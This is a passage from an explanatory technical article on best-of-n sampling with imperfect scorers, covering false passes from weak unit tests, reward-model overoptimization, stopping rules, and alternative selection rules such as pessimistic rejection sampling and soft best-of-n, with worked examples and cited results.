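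A selection rule can improve quality more than best-of-n for the same number of samples, yet less for the same divergence. A threshold rule that accepts only the top 1/64 of outputs needs 64 samples on average, the same as best-of-64. With normally distributed quality, it gains 2.51 standard deviations, compared with 2.34 for best-of-64, but its divergence is 4.16 nats, compared with 3.17. Lowering the cut-off until its divergence is also 3.17 nats reduces its gain to 2.14 standard deviations. Beirami and colleagues find the same pattern in win rates, and they leave open how to design a method that makes the best use of both computation and divergence.

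## Imperfect scorers: why more samples can make the answer worse

The last section assumed that the score was the true quality. Real scorers make mistakes, and a larger n gives best-of-n more chances to pick an answer that the scorer overrates. If the scorer is a pass-or-fail test, extra samples raise the chance of returning a correct answer only up to a ceiling, and they also raise the chance of returning a wrong answer that passes. If the scorer gives graded scores, extra samples can make the returned answer worse.

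### The ceiling set by false passes

Suppose the base policy solves a problem with probability p. A test accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. A sample is correct and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p) × f. The share of passing answers that are correct is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

This expression does not contain n, so drawing more samples does not change the probability that a passing answer is correct. It only makes it more likely that some answer passes, and the test cannot tell the passing answers apart. With f = 2%, 72% of passing answers are correct if p is 5%, but only 5% are correct if p is 0.1%.

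The chance that the user receives a correct answer is this share multiplied by the chance that at least one sample passes, as Iyengar proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). The table shows the results for f = 2%, assuming that best-of-n chooses at random among the samples that pass.

| p | n | Correct answer, exact checker | Correct answer, imperfect test | Wrong answer that passed | Nothing passed |
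|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 40% | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| 5% | 50 | 92% | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 18% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% | 5% | 95% | 0% |

With few samples, the imperfect test finds correct answers almost as often as an exact checker. Iyengar shows the shortfall is at most n × f. With many samples, success levels off at the ceiling. The ceiling is lowest for problems with a small p, which need many samples. For 90% of passing answers to be correct, the test can accept at most about one in 170 wrong answers when p is 5%, and about one in 9,000 when p is 0.1%.

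The ceiling can also stop an imitation policy from overtaking its best demonstrator. In the earlier example of five programmers, the model needed only three samples to beat the best programmer when the checker was exact. If the checker passes more than about 26% of faulty programs, the model can't beat that programmer with any number of samples.

Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling if the test passes some wrong ones. If the test in the table rejected half of all correct answers, the ceiling at p = 5% would fall from 72% to 57%. A test that never passes a wrong answer has a ceiling of 100% as long as it accepts some correct answers, but the more of them it rejects, the more samples it needs.

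### Weak unit tests

A programmer's test suite is the textbook example of a test with false passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the few tests that come with each task as the scorer, and much more thorough tests, written later by other researchers, to judge which programs were actually correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

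Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For many models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single unselected program. Such a model cannot catch up with GPT-4o by sampling, however many programs it generates. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. One task, for example, was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

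Some of the false passes are debatable. The tasks often do not say what a program should do with unusual input, such as an empty list, so a program can make a reasonable choice and still fail the extended tests. Stroebl and colleagues expect this to affect weak and strong models alike but did not test it. The tasks are also simple, and people wrote the original tests. A developer with a new task may have to rely on tests written by a model, and those tests could be wrong in different ways.

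For a single problem, the share of passing answers that are correct is the same for every n, but across a set of problems it falls as n grows, because the easy problems pass early and the later passes come mostly from hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The language model solves the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, on 87% of attempts, and the other 42% on 13% of attempts. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests.

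With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the program is correct 58% of the time. If it comes on the third, the program is correct only 42% of the time, so it is more likely to be wrong than right. After one attempt, the user receives a correct program for 56% of tasks and a wrong one for 11%. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 72% and 28%.

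Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct program does good, the best policy here is to stop after two attempts, and unlimited attempts are worse than one. If it does ten times that much harm, it is best to make no attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also ran this analysis on the actual programs, setting the penalty for a wrong program at up to eight times the benefit of a correct one. At a penalty of four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At lower penalties, the best limit varied widely because false passes rose quickly with more attempts for some models and slowly for others. The researchers could not explain this difference.

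### Stronger models and additional judges

Iyengar found what looks like the opposite pattern on HumanEval. Across 17 models, wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose Vicuna-7B wrote correct programs 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. Then 88% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs would be correct and 97% of GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o's wrong programs are much more likely to pass.

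A plausible reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly correct, so only a thorough test can detect their errors. Because f depends on both the base policy and the test, a developer who changes models has to measure it again.

Running the same fixed tests again usually does not help, because a program that passed by luck will pass again. Taking a majority vote among several language models that judge the answer helps only if the judges make different mistakes. The ceiling falls if the vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

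Iyengar tested this with recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. For a problem that the model solves half the time, those rates would lower the ceiling from 64.7% to 64.1%. The measured success rate hardly changed.

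On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. The same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples. More judging can therefore be worthwhile, but a developer has to test it on the kind of problem they want to solve.

### From passing to ranking

With graded scores, best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer instead of a random passing one. As n grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, and accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest-scoring outputs, if that share converges. Iyengar proves this limit. The ceiling for a pass-or-fail test is the special case in which all passing answers share the top score.

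A scorer's accuracy on typical answers is therefore a poor guide to its performance at large n. Iyengar compared two ways of selecting an answer, choosing among those a judge had accepted and taking the one scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, Weaver's top choice was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% achieved with a single call to a judge.

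A good scorer's top answers are nearly all correct, but a poor scorer's may be mostly mistakes, in which case accuracy falls as n grows. Accuracy declined beyond 400 samples with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, and levelled off at around 100 with the selectors that Brown and colleagues tested.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this decline for graded quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied how true quality changes as selection against a reward model gets stronger. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as true quality.

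The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters on human demonstrations, which makes it an imitation policy.
2. Generate pairs of its answers and label the one with the higher gold score as better, for 100,000 pairs in all.
3. Train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels.
4. Run best-of-n with a smaller model as the scorer, and record the gold scores of the selected answers.

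The labels contained no random noise, so any error in a smaller model came from its limited size or training data, or from being used on unfamiliar answers. As n grew, the average gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the curves:

true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, calculated from n with the standard formula. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. True quality is the gold score in standard deviations, with the base policy's average set to zero. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Its predictions held up, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

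The α term alone would give a straight line in d. That is roughly what a perfect scorer would produce for normally distributed quality, since the ceiling in the last section was also proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The β term bends the line downwards. To find the peak, set the slope, α − 2βd, to zero:

- the peak is at d = α/(2β), or a KL divergence of α²/(4β²) nats
- true quality at the peak is α²/(4β)
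- true quality is back at the base policy's average at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, true quality peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, where it is 1.25 standard deviations above the base policy's average. If β is 0.4, the peak comes at 1.56 nats, or about 12 samples, and the gain is half as large. With 1,400 samples, that scorer would choose answers no better than the base policy's average. Doubling β cuts the best n by a factor of more than 100 in this example because n grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

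Both constants changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the reward model's number of parameters. β fell as the reward model grew, so true quality began to fall only after more selection. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance at any size. A larger base policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because it started from a higher level, but its true quality peaked at nearly the same divergence as the smaller policy's. The researchers compared only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence of a general rule.

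### Why noise alone does not cause a decline

Random errors in the scores reduce the benefit of selection, but they don't necessarily make it harmful. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average answer then comes from true quality and half from noise. Best-of-100 gains 1.77 standard deviations of true quality, compared with 2.51 with a perfect scorer, and the gain keeps growing with n.

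A decline therefore requires a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a reward model's failure on answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may always score longer answers higher. Selection then favours ever longer answers, even after extra length stops helping. Noise that produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does could also cause a decline.

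The paper's answers to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water show both the pattern and a weakness of the experiment. The base policy's single sample was a rambling answer about mussels. Best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. The gold model can evidently be wrong too, so its scores don't perfectly reflect what people would prefer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture mistakes of this kind.

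They also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning against the same reward models. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach its peak in true quality, which was somewhat higher. For the same reward model, 6 nats may be past the peak for best-of-n but short of it for reinforcement learning. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. The two methods looked more alike when true quality was plotted against the proxy score.

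### The best right answer against the best wrong one

The law of Gao and colleagues describes the decline but doesn't derive it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives it from the scores, for problems with right and wrong answers. If each sample is correct with probability p, about n × p of the n samples are correct and n × (1 − p) are wrong. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the highest-scoring correct sample beats the highest-scoring wrong one, so only those two scores affect whether the answer is correct.

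Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. If both samples are correct or both are wrong, the scorer's choice makes no difference. If only one is correct, choosing at random would preserve the single-sample success rate, so any scorer that does better than chance improves it. With large n, the result depends on the highest scores that correct and wrong answers receive, not on their typical scores.

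Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The means determine whether the second sample helps, and the standard deviations, or spreads, determine what happens with very many samples, which gives four patterns. The last column uses Yano and colleagues' measurements of real reward models; two of its figures are calculated from theirs by subtraction.

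| Correct answers' scores, compared with wrong answers' | Accuracy as n grows | Share of measured cases |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | Rises towards 100% | 18% |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Rises, then falls towards zero | 71% |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Falls, then rises towards 100% | 1% |
| Lower mean, narrower spread | Falls towards zero | 10% |

The second pattern is overoptimization. The scorer rates correct answers higher on average, so drawing a few samples helps. But the scores of wrong answers vary more, so as the number of samples grows, a wrong answer eventually gets the highest score.

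Even when accuracy approaches 100%, it does so more slowly than with an exact checker. With normally distributed scores, the failure rate on a single problem falls roughly as a power of n instead of exponentially. For example, if the scores of correct answers have 1.3 times the spread of those of wrong answers, ten times as many samples cut the failure rate by a factor of about five, ignoring slowly changing terms.

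### Locating the turning point

In the overoptimization pattern, we can estimate when the wrong answers catch up. As the last section showed, the best of n normal scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two best scores equal gives

μc + σc × √(2 ln n) = μw + σw × √(2 ln n)

and solving for n gives the turnover:

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2 × (σw − σc)²) )

Suppose the means are 1 apart and the spreads are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. The exponent is 1/(2 × 0.09), or 5.6, so n* is about 260. n* is very sensitive to the spreads. It is about 270,000 if the wrong answers' spread is 1.2, but only about 7 if it is 1.5.

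Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover, and it is not the exact best n. In the worked case, if half of all samples are correct, a numerical calculation gives these approximate accuracies:

| n | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 10–20 | 71% |
| 260 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 58% |
| 4,000 | 49% |

Accuracy peaks at an n far below n* and drops below the single-sample level only at an n far above it. n* differs from both points partly because √(2 ln n) overstates the highest of n scores at practical sample sizes, and partly because wrong answers start to lower accuracy before they overtake the right ones. Yano and colleagues report good agreement between n* and the best n in their own tests on artificial normal scores, so the size of the error probably depends on the settings.

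### What real reward models do

To test the theory on real scores, Yano and colleagues used the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had released, covering 2,878 problem-model pairs. They scored the samples with six highly ranked reward models and simulated best-of-n 1,000 times for each sample size.

Their summary covers three pairings of a model with a problem set, each scored by all six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. That is the condition for overoptimization, but accuracy over all problems mostly kept rising. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen reward model, accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. Among the cases that the researchers class as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

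Part of the explanation may be that n* is beyond 8,192 for many problems. The shape of the score distribution also matters, because only the upper tail affects the result. On the school mathematics problems, wrong answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side with all six reward models. A few very low scores widen the spread without making wrong answers more likely to win, so comparing spreads can predict a decline that doesn't happen.

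The normal distribution only roughly approximates the scores. For one of the reward models, it fit 45% of the sets of correct answers and 23% of the sets of wrong ones by a standard test. The formula for n* assumes normal scores, but the general argument about upper tails does not.

At the largest n, whether a problem counts as a success may also depend on a handful of answers, because different draws of 8,192 from the same 10,000 samples usually share several of the top-scoring ones. Averaging over many problems reduces this uncertainty, but a curve for a single problem can be misleading.

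### Stopping without knowing which answers are correct

A developer who knew the two score distributions could stop before the decline. In practice, nobody has labelled the samples for a new problem as correct or wrong. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the scores:

1. Draw at least 32 samples and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
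3. If the lower group has the wider spread, calculate n* from the fitted means and spreads.
4. Stop if the number of samples drawn has reached n*, and return the highest-scoring answer so far. Otherwise draw more and repeat from step 2, up to a fixed budget.

The rule sets a minimum of 32 because the approximation behind n* is unreliable for very small samples. It also assumes that the scores form two roughly normal groups, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. This assumption can easily fail. If every sample is wrong, for example, the fit may separate tidy wrong answers from garbled ones and treat the tidy ones as correct.

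Correct answers must also score higher on average, which they did in 89% of the measured cases. If they score lower and have the narrower spread, the rule normally keeps sampling, so it does no better or worse than ordinary best-of-n. The rule can do harm if they score lower and have the wider spread, because it may stop just before accuracy recovers. This condition held in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers to be at least one point apart would reduce that share to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of cases in which stopping early could help from 71% to 57%.

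In the experiments, the rule's main benefit was that it used fewer samples. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen reward model and a budget of 8,192 samples, it used 28% fewer samples and barely changed overall accuracy, which was 39.4% with the rule and 39.5% without it. On the reward-hacking cases, the rule raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 15.7% that ordinary best-of-32 achieved, so it often stopped too late or not at all. With some smaller budgets, it lowered overall accuracy slightly.

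The gain was larger with a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose scores led to more overoptimization. The rule saved 32% of the samples at the same budget and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. Yano and colleagues also found that the rule did as well as or better than five versions of an earlier stopping method for the same number of samples, especially with large budgets. These results are averages over mathematics and programming problems, and the rule isn't guaranteed to come close to the best n on any particular problem.

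## How good the scorer must be, and selection rules that resist its errors

Stopping sampling in time can avoid the worst of overoptimization, but best-of-n may still be the wrong rule when the scorer is a trained model. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, another rule can give a better guarantee than best-of-n, even with the ideal n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is about as good as any rule can be. The results are compatible because the two papers measure success and the scorer's error differently.

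### Regret and the coverage coefficient

Regret is the gap in average true quality between a selection rule's outputs and those of some better policy. If the better policy's outputs average 80 points and the rule's average 72, the regret is 8 points.

A selection rule can't fairly be compared with a policy whose outputs the base policy almost never produces. Huang and colleagues therefore describe each comparison policy by its coverage coefficient, C, which is the likelihood ratio averaged over that policy's outputs. (Coverage itself is a different quantity.) A policy that draws only from the base policy's top 10% has a ratio of 10 on every output, so C is 10. For the earlier policy that gives a good answer 90% of the time instead of 50%, C is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.64.

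They measure the scorer by its mean squared error, ε². This is the squared difference between score and true quality, averaged over the base policy's outputs. Developers can keep this average small by training the scorer on samples from the base policy, but selection changes which outputs matter. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, limits how much worse the scorer can get:

average error on a policy's outputs ≤ √(C × ε²)

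If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error could be as high as 0.5 for a policy with C = 100. For best-of-n, C is at most n²/(2n − 1), which is one more than the chi-squared bound given earlier and is about n/2. The scorer's average error on best-of-64 outputs can therefore be up to 5.7 times ε.

### A limit for every selection rule

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee a regret below

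¼ × √(C × ε²)

More exactly, this lower bound holds for any rule, however much computation it uses, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base policy allows. For each rule and C, there are a true quality function, a scorer with mean squared error ε², and a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C for which the rule's regret is at least this large.

A simple example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a base policy writes in 16 equally common styles, and the scorer gives every output 0.5. The true quality is 0.5 in 15 of the styles and 0.7 in the other. The mean squared error is 0.2²/16, so ε is 0.05. A policy that always uses the best style has C = 16. The scores don't identify that style, and any rule must use at least one of the 16 styles no more than a sixteenth of the time. If that style is the best one, the regret is at least 15/16 of 0.2, or about 0.19.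 The theorem's bound is 0.05 here, which is conservative.

The limit concerns the worst case, so a scorer with a large ε can still be useful. For example, adding 0.3 to every score would raise ε without changing which outputs best-of-n selects.

### Where best-of-n falls short

For quality on a scale from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues show that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

C × ln(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

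provided that n is large enough compared with C. The first term covers the risk that the samples include nothing as good as the comparison policy's outputs, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the cost of the scorer's errors, and it grows without limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100 samples. In practice a developer knows neither C nor ε for a given prompt, so the turning point is hard to find.

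Even at the ideal n, the guarantee for best-of-n is only about (C × ε²)^(1/3), compared with (C × ε²)^(1/2) for the general limit. If C × ε² is 0.001, these are 0.1 and 0.03. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly, so a better proof could not improve the guarantee. Cutting the scorer's mean squared error by a factor of 1,000 lowers the general limit by a factor of 32, but lowers the guarantee for best-of-n by a factor of only about 10.

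Best-of-n has a single setting, n. Increasing it finds better outputs but also makes the policy more likely to select outputs on which the scorer is unreliable.

Best-of-n does match the general limit, up to a logarithmic factor, when the comparison policy's largest likelihood ratio is small, and not only its average. A suitable n is then the largest ratio times ln(1/ε). Problems with right and wrong answers meet this condition whenever it is reasonable to expect success. If the base policy is correct with probability p, the ideal policy draws from the correct answers in their original proportions, so its average and largest ratios are both 1/p.

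With graded quality, C and the largest likelihood ratio can be very different. If quality is normally distributed, a tilted policy that raises average quality by one standard deviation has C = 2.7, but its likelihood ratios have no upper limit.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues propose a rule with two settings. The number of samples, n, controls the computation, and a separate number, β, controls how far the rule trusts the scorer. It works as follows:

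1. Draw n outputs and score them.
2. Give each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. Choose the cut-off λ so that the weights average one.
3. Draw up to n fresh outputs, one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − λ)/(maximum score − λ), or never if its score is below λ. Return the first one accepted.
4. If the rule accepts none of them, return one further draw, whatever its score.

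The four scores in the opening section were 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, on a scale with a maximum of 1. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.4 and the weights are 3, 0, 1 and 0. Outputs that score 0.7 become three times as likely as before, and outputs that score 0.5 keep their original probability. In step 3, the rule accepts them with probabilities of 50% and 17%, respectively. With β = 1, all four outputs keep some weight, and the best one has a weight of only 1.28. With β = 0.05, only the best output keeps any weight.

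The weights approximate the policy that maximises the average score minus a multiple of the chi-squared divergence, which equals C − 1 for that policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the scorer's error on a policy's outputs, and the bound grows with the policy's C. The penalty therefore marks down a policy for how wrong its scores might be, which is why the method's name refers to pessimism.

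The rule's regret is at most a constant times the sum √(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √(C × ε²), which matches the general limit up to a constant. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, because further samples only bring the rule closer to the same target policy. Performance can still decline as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it won't fall below that level.

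The usual KL penalty makes the weights grow exponentially with the score, and Huang and colleagues point out that rejection sampling then needs a very large number of samples. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the likelihood ratios can reach about 22,000 under the KL penalty but never exceed 11 under the pessimistic rule. The number of samples needed grows with these ratios.

### Results on school mathematics

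Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school mathematics problems, and on two other benchmarks. They generated 20,000 answers to each problem and resampled from these to simulate both best-of-n and the pessimistic rule. With OASST, the smallest of four reward models, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of the pessimistic rule kept rising. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the base policy for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with a budget of 8,192 samples.

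| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

The pessimistic rule clearly did better only with the worst scorer, and even then it did little more than break even. The comparison also favours it, since the researchers used the best β for the pessimistic rule but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. The experiment therefore shows that the rule protects against drawing far too many samples, but not that it beats best-of-n with a good n. Sriraman and Block read the same paper's results as mostly favouring best-of-n once n is well chosen, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed.

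Huang and colleagues attribute the small differences to their benchmarks, which mark answers as right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal in this case. They expect a larger gap when the grading is finer, for example when it covers the correctness of a whole proof, but they have not tested this.

### The case for win rates

Sriraman and Block object to measuring a reward model by its mean squared error. Doubling every score doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it can greatly increase the squared error. Reward models also learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so nobody ever observes the "true" numerical quality that the squared error is measured against.

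They instead use the pairwise error, which is how often the scorer and the true ranking disagree about which of two outputs drawn from the base policy is better. If either the scorer or the true ranking has a tie and the other does not, that counts as half a disagreement. They also judge a selection rule by its win rate against a single base-policy output, so regret becomes a difference in win rates.

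The central step of the proof follows from the cap on likelihood ratios. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the scorer misjudges comparisons between a selected output and an ordinary one at most n times as often as comparisons between two ordinary ones. If it misjudges 1% of ordinary comparisons, it misjudges at most 10% of those between best-of-10 and the base policy. Best-of-10 wins 91% of these comparisons according to the scorer, so its true win rate is at least 81%. For best-of-50, the same calculation subtracts 50 points from 98%. The resulting lower bound of 48% is below half, so it no longer guarantees that selection helps.

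The full regret bound has a second term for the share of the comparison policy's probability that best-of-n cannot reproduce because it exceeds roughly n times the base probability. Sriraman and Block also prove that, when n is well chosen, no selection rule can improve on best-of-n's guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. The proof of this result assumes that no single output has positive probability, the same idealisation that made the KL formula look exact.

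Even an optimal guarantee can be weak. If a scorer misjudges 20% of pairs, the error term reaches 100% at n = 5, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Such an error rate is realistic, since WebGPT's contractors disagreed with one another more often than that. The paper contains no experiments, so the evidence that best-of-n does well in practice comes from other work.

### Picking at random from the top

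Best-of-n can still suffer overoptimization when judged by win rate, so Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant. It draws n outputs, ranks them by score, and returns a random one from the top n/M, rounded up, where M is chosen in advance. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring outputs. The rule approximates a quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs, with q = 1/M.

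The rule makes no output more than M times as likely as under the base policy, however many samples it draws, so the error term in the guarantee is M times the pairwise error and does not grow with n. Drawing n samples instead of infinitely many lowers the win rate by at most 1/n. With M = 10, a perfect scorer and many samples, the rule wins 95% of comparisons with the base policy. If the pairwise error is 1%, it wins at least about 85%, whether n is a thousand or a million.

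The variant is easier to run than pessimistic rejection sampling because it needs no estimated cut-off and no second batch of samples. Sriraman and Block also prove that its regret in win rate can be arbitrarily many times smaller than that of the pessimistic rule, even with the best β. But a developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever a decline at large n is not a concern.

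All these guarantees weaken when the opponent is not the base policy. People often compare a model's answers with those of a stronger model. The error term then grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for an output to the base policy's probability for the same output. L could be enormous for two different language models.

### The assumptions that separate the two results

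| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | Win rate against the base policy |
| Scorer's error | Mean squared error of the scores | Share of pairs ranked wrongly |
| Distance of the comparison policy | Average likelihood ratio, C | Probability in excess of M times the base policy's |
| Best-of-n with the ideal n | Optimal only if the largest likelihood ratio is small | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
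| Best-of-n with n too large | Overoptimizes | Overoptimizes |

The first row accounts for much of the disagreement. The cases that Huang and colleagues construct against best-of-n involve rare outputs with large differences in quality, which can greatly change an average but hardly affect a win rate. If one selected answer in 100 is disastrous, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, however much damage that answer does. Win rate is a reasonable measure of the everyday quality of chat replies, but a poor one when a few very bad answers matter more than many slightly better ones.

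Neither pairwise error nor squared error is the stricter measure of the scorer in all cases. Multiplying perfectly accurate scores by ten makes the squared error large but leaves the pairwise error at zero, because the order of the outputs doesn't change. If most outputs are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can put many pairs in the wrong order, so the pairwise error is substantial even though the squared error is close to zero.

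The pairwise measure can also overstate a scorer's errors on problems with right and wrong answers, because at least half of all pairs are true ties. A scorer that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but never gives two answers the same score, loses half a point on each tie. Its pairwise error is therefore at least 25%, even though best-of-n with this scorer picks a correct answer whenever the sample contains one.

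### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, the randomised rule mentioned earlier, picks one of the n samples, each with probability proportional to e^(β × score). (A larger β here means more trust in the scorer, the opposite of its effect in the pessimistic rule.) For the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, setting β to 10 gives probabilities of about 86%, 2%, 12% and 1%. At β = 0 the choice is uniform, which gives the base policy, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-n. Unlike best-of-n, it depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

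With β fixed, drawing more samples brings soft best-of-n closer to the tilted policy with λ = β, which is optimal under a KL penalty when the scores are right. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted policy to the soft best-of-n policy is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 14 samples at β = 2 and about 55,000 at β = 10, so the bound is useful only for mild selection.

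*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* compares best-of-n with soft best-of-n when the scores are wrong. Its bound on the regret of best-of-n depends on the scorer's largest error on any output. Its bound for soft best-of-n uses an average that gives extra weight to large errors, and adds a term, ln(C)/β, because the rule doesn't always take the top score. Soft best-of-n can therefore have the better guarantee if the scorer's worst errors are much larger than its typical ones. These bounds are hard to apply to long texts because C, here one divided by the base probability of the very best outputs, is usually extremely large.

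They also tested both rules with Olmo 2, a small open model, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A language model judged how harmless the answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. The effect was small, with all the plotted scores within a few hundredths of 0.5.

### Tuning the amount of selection

Soft best-of-n still needs a value for β, just as best-of-n needs a value for n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to choose either one, called HedgeTune. It requires a set of outputs that have both a proxy score and a trusted score, perhaps from a model too expensive to run on every sample. For best-of-n, it has three steps:

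1. Convert each proxy score to a quantile u, between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the average trusted score at each u.
3. Weight these averages by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the density derived earlier, and find the n at which the weighted average stops rising.

Suppose an output at quantile u of the proxy score has a trusted score of u − u⁹. The trusted score rises with the proxy score up to about the 76th percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The expected trusted score of best-of-n is 8n/((n + 1)(n + 9)), which is 0.40 for a single sample, peaks at 0.50 for three, and drops to 0.07 for a hundred. The calculation needs only one labelled batch, without new samples for each n.

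Soft best-of-n works best at the β where the proxy score and true quality have zero covariance among the outputs it returns. So β should increase until higher scores no longer tend to go with higher quality among those outputs.

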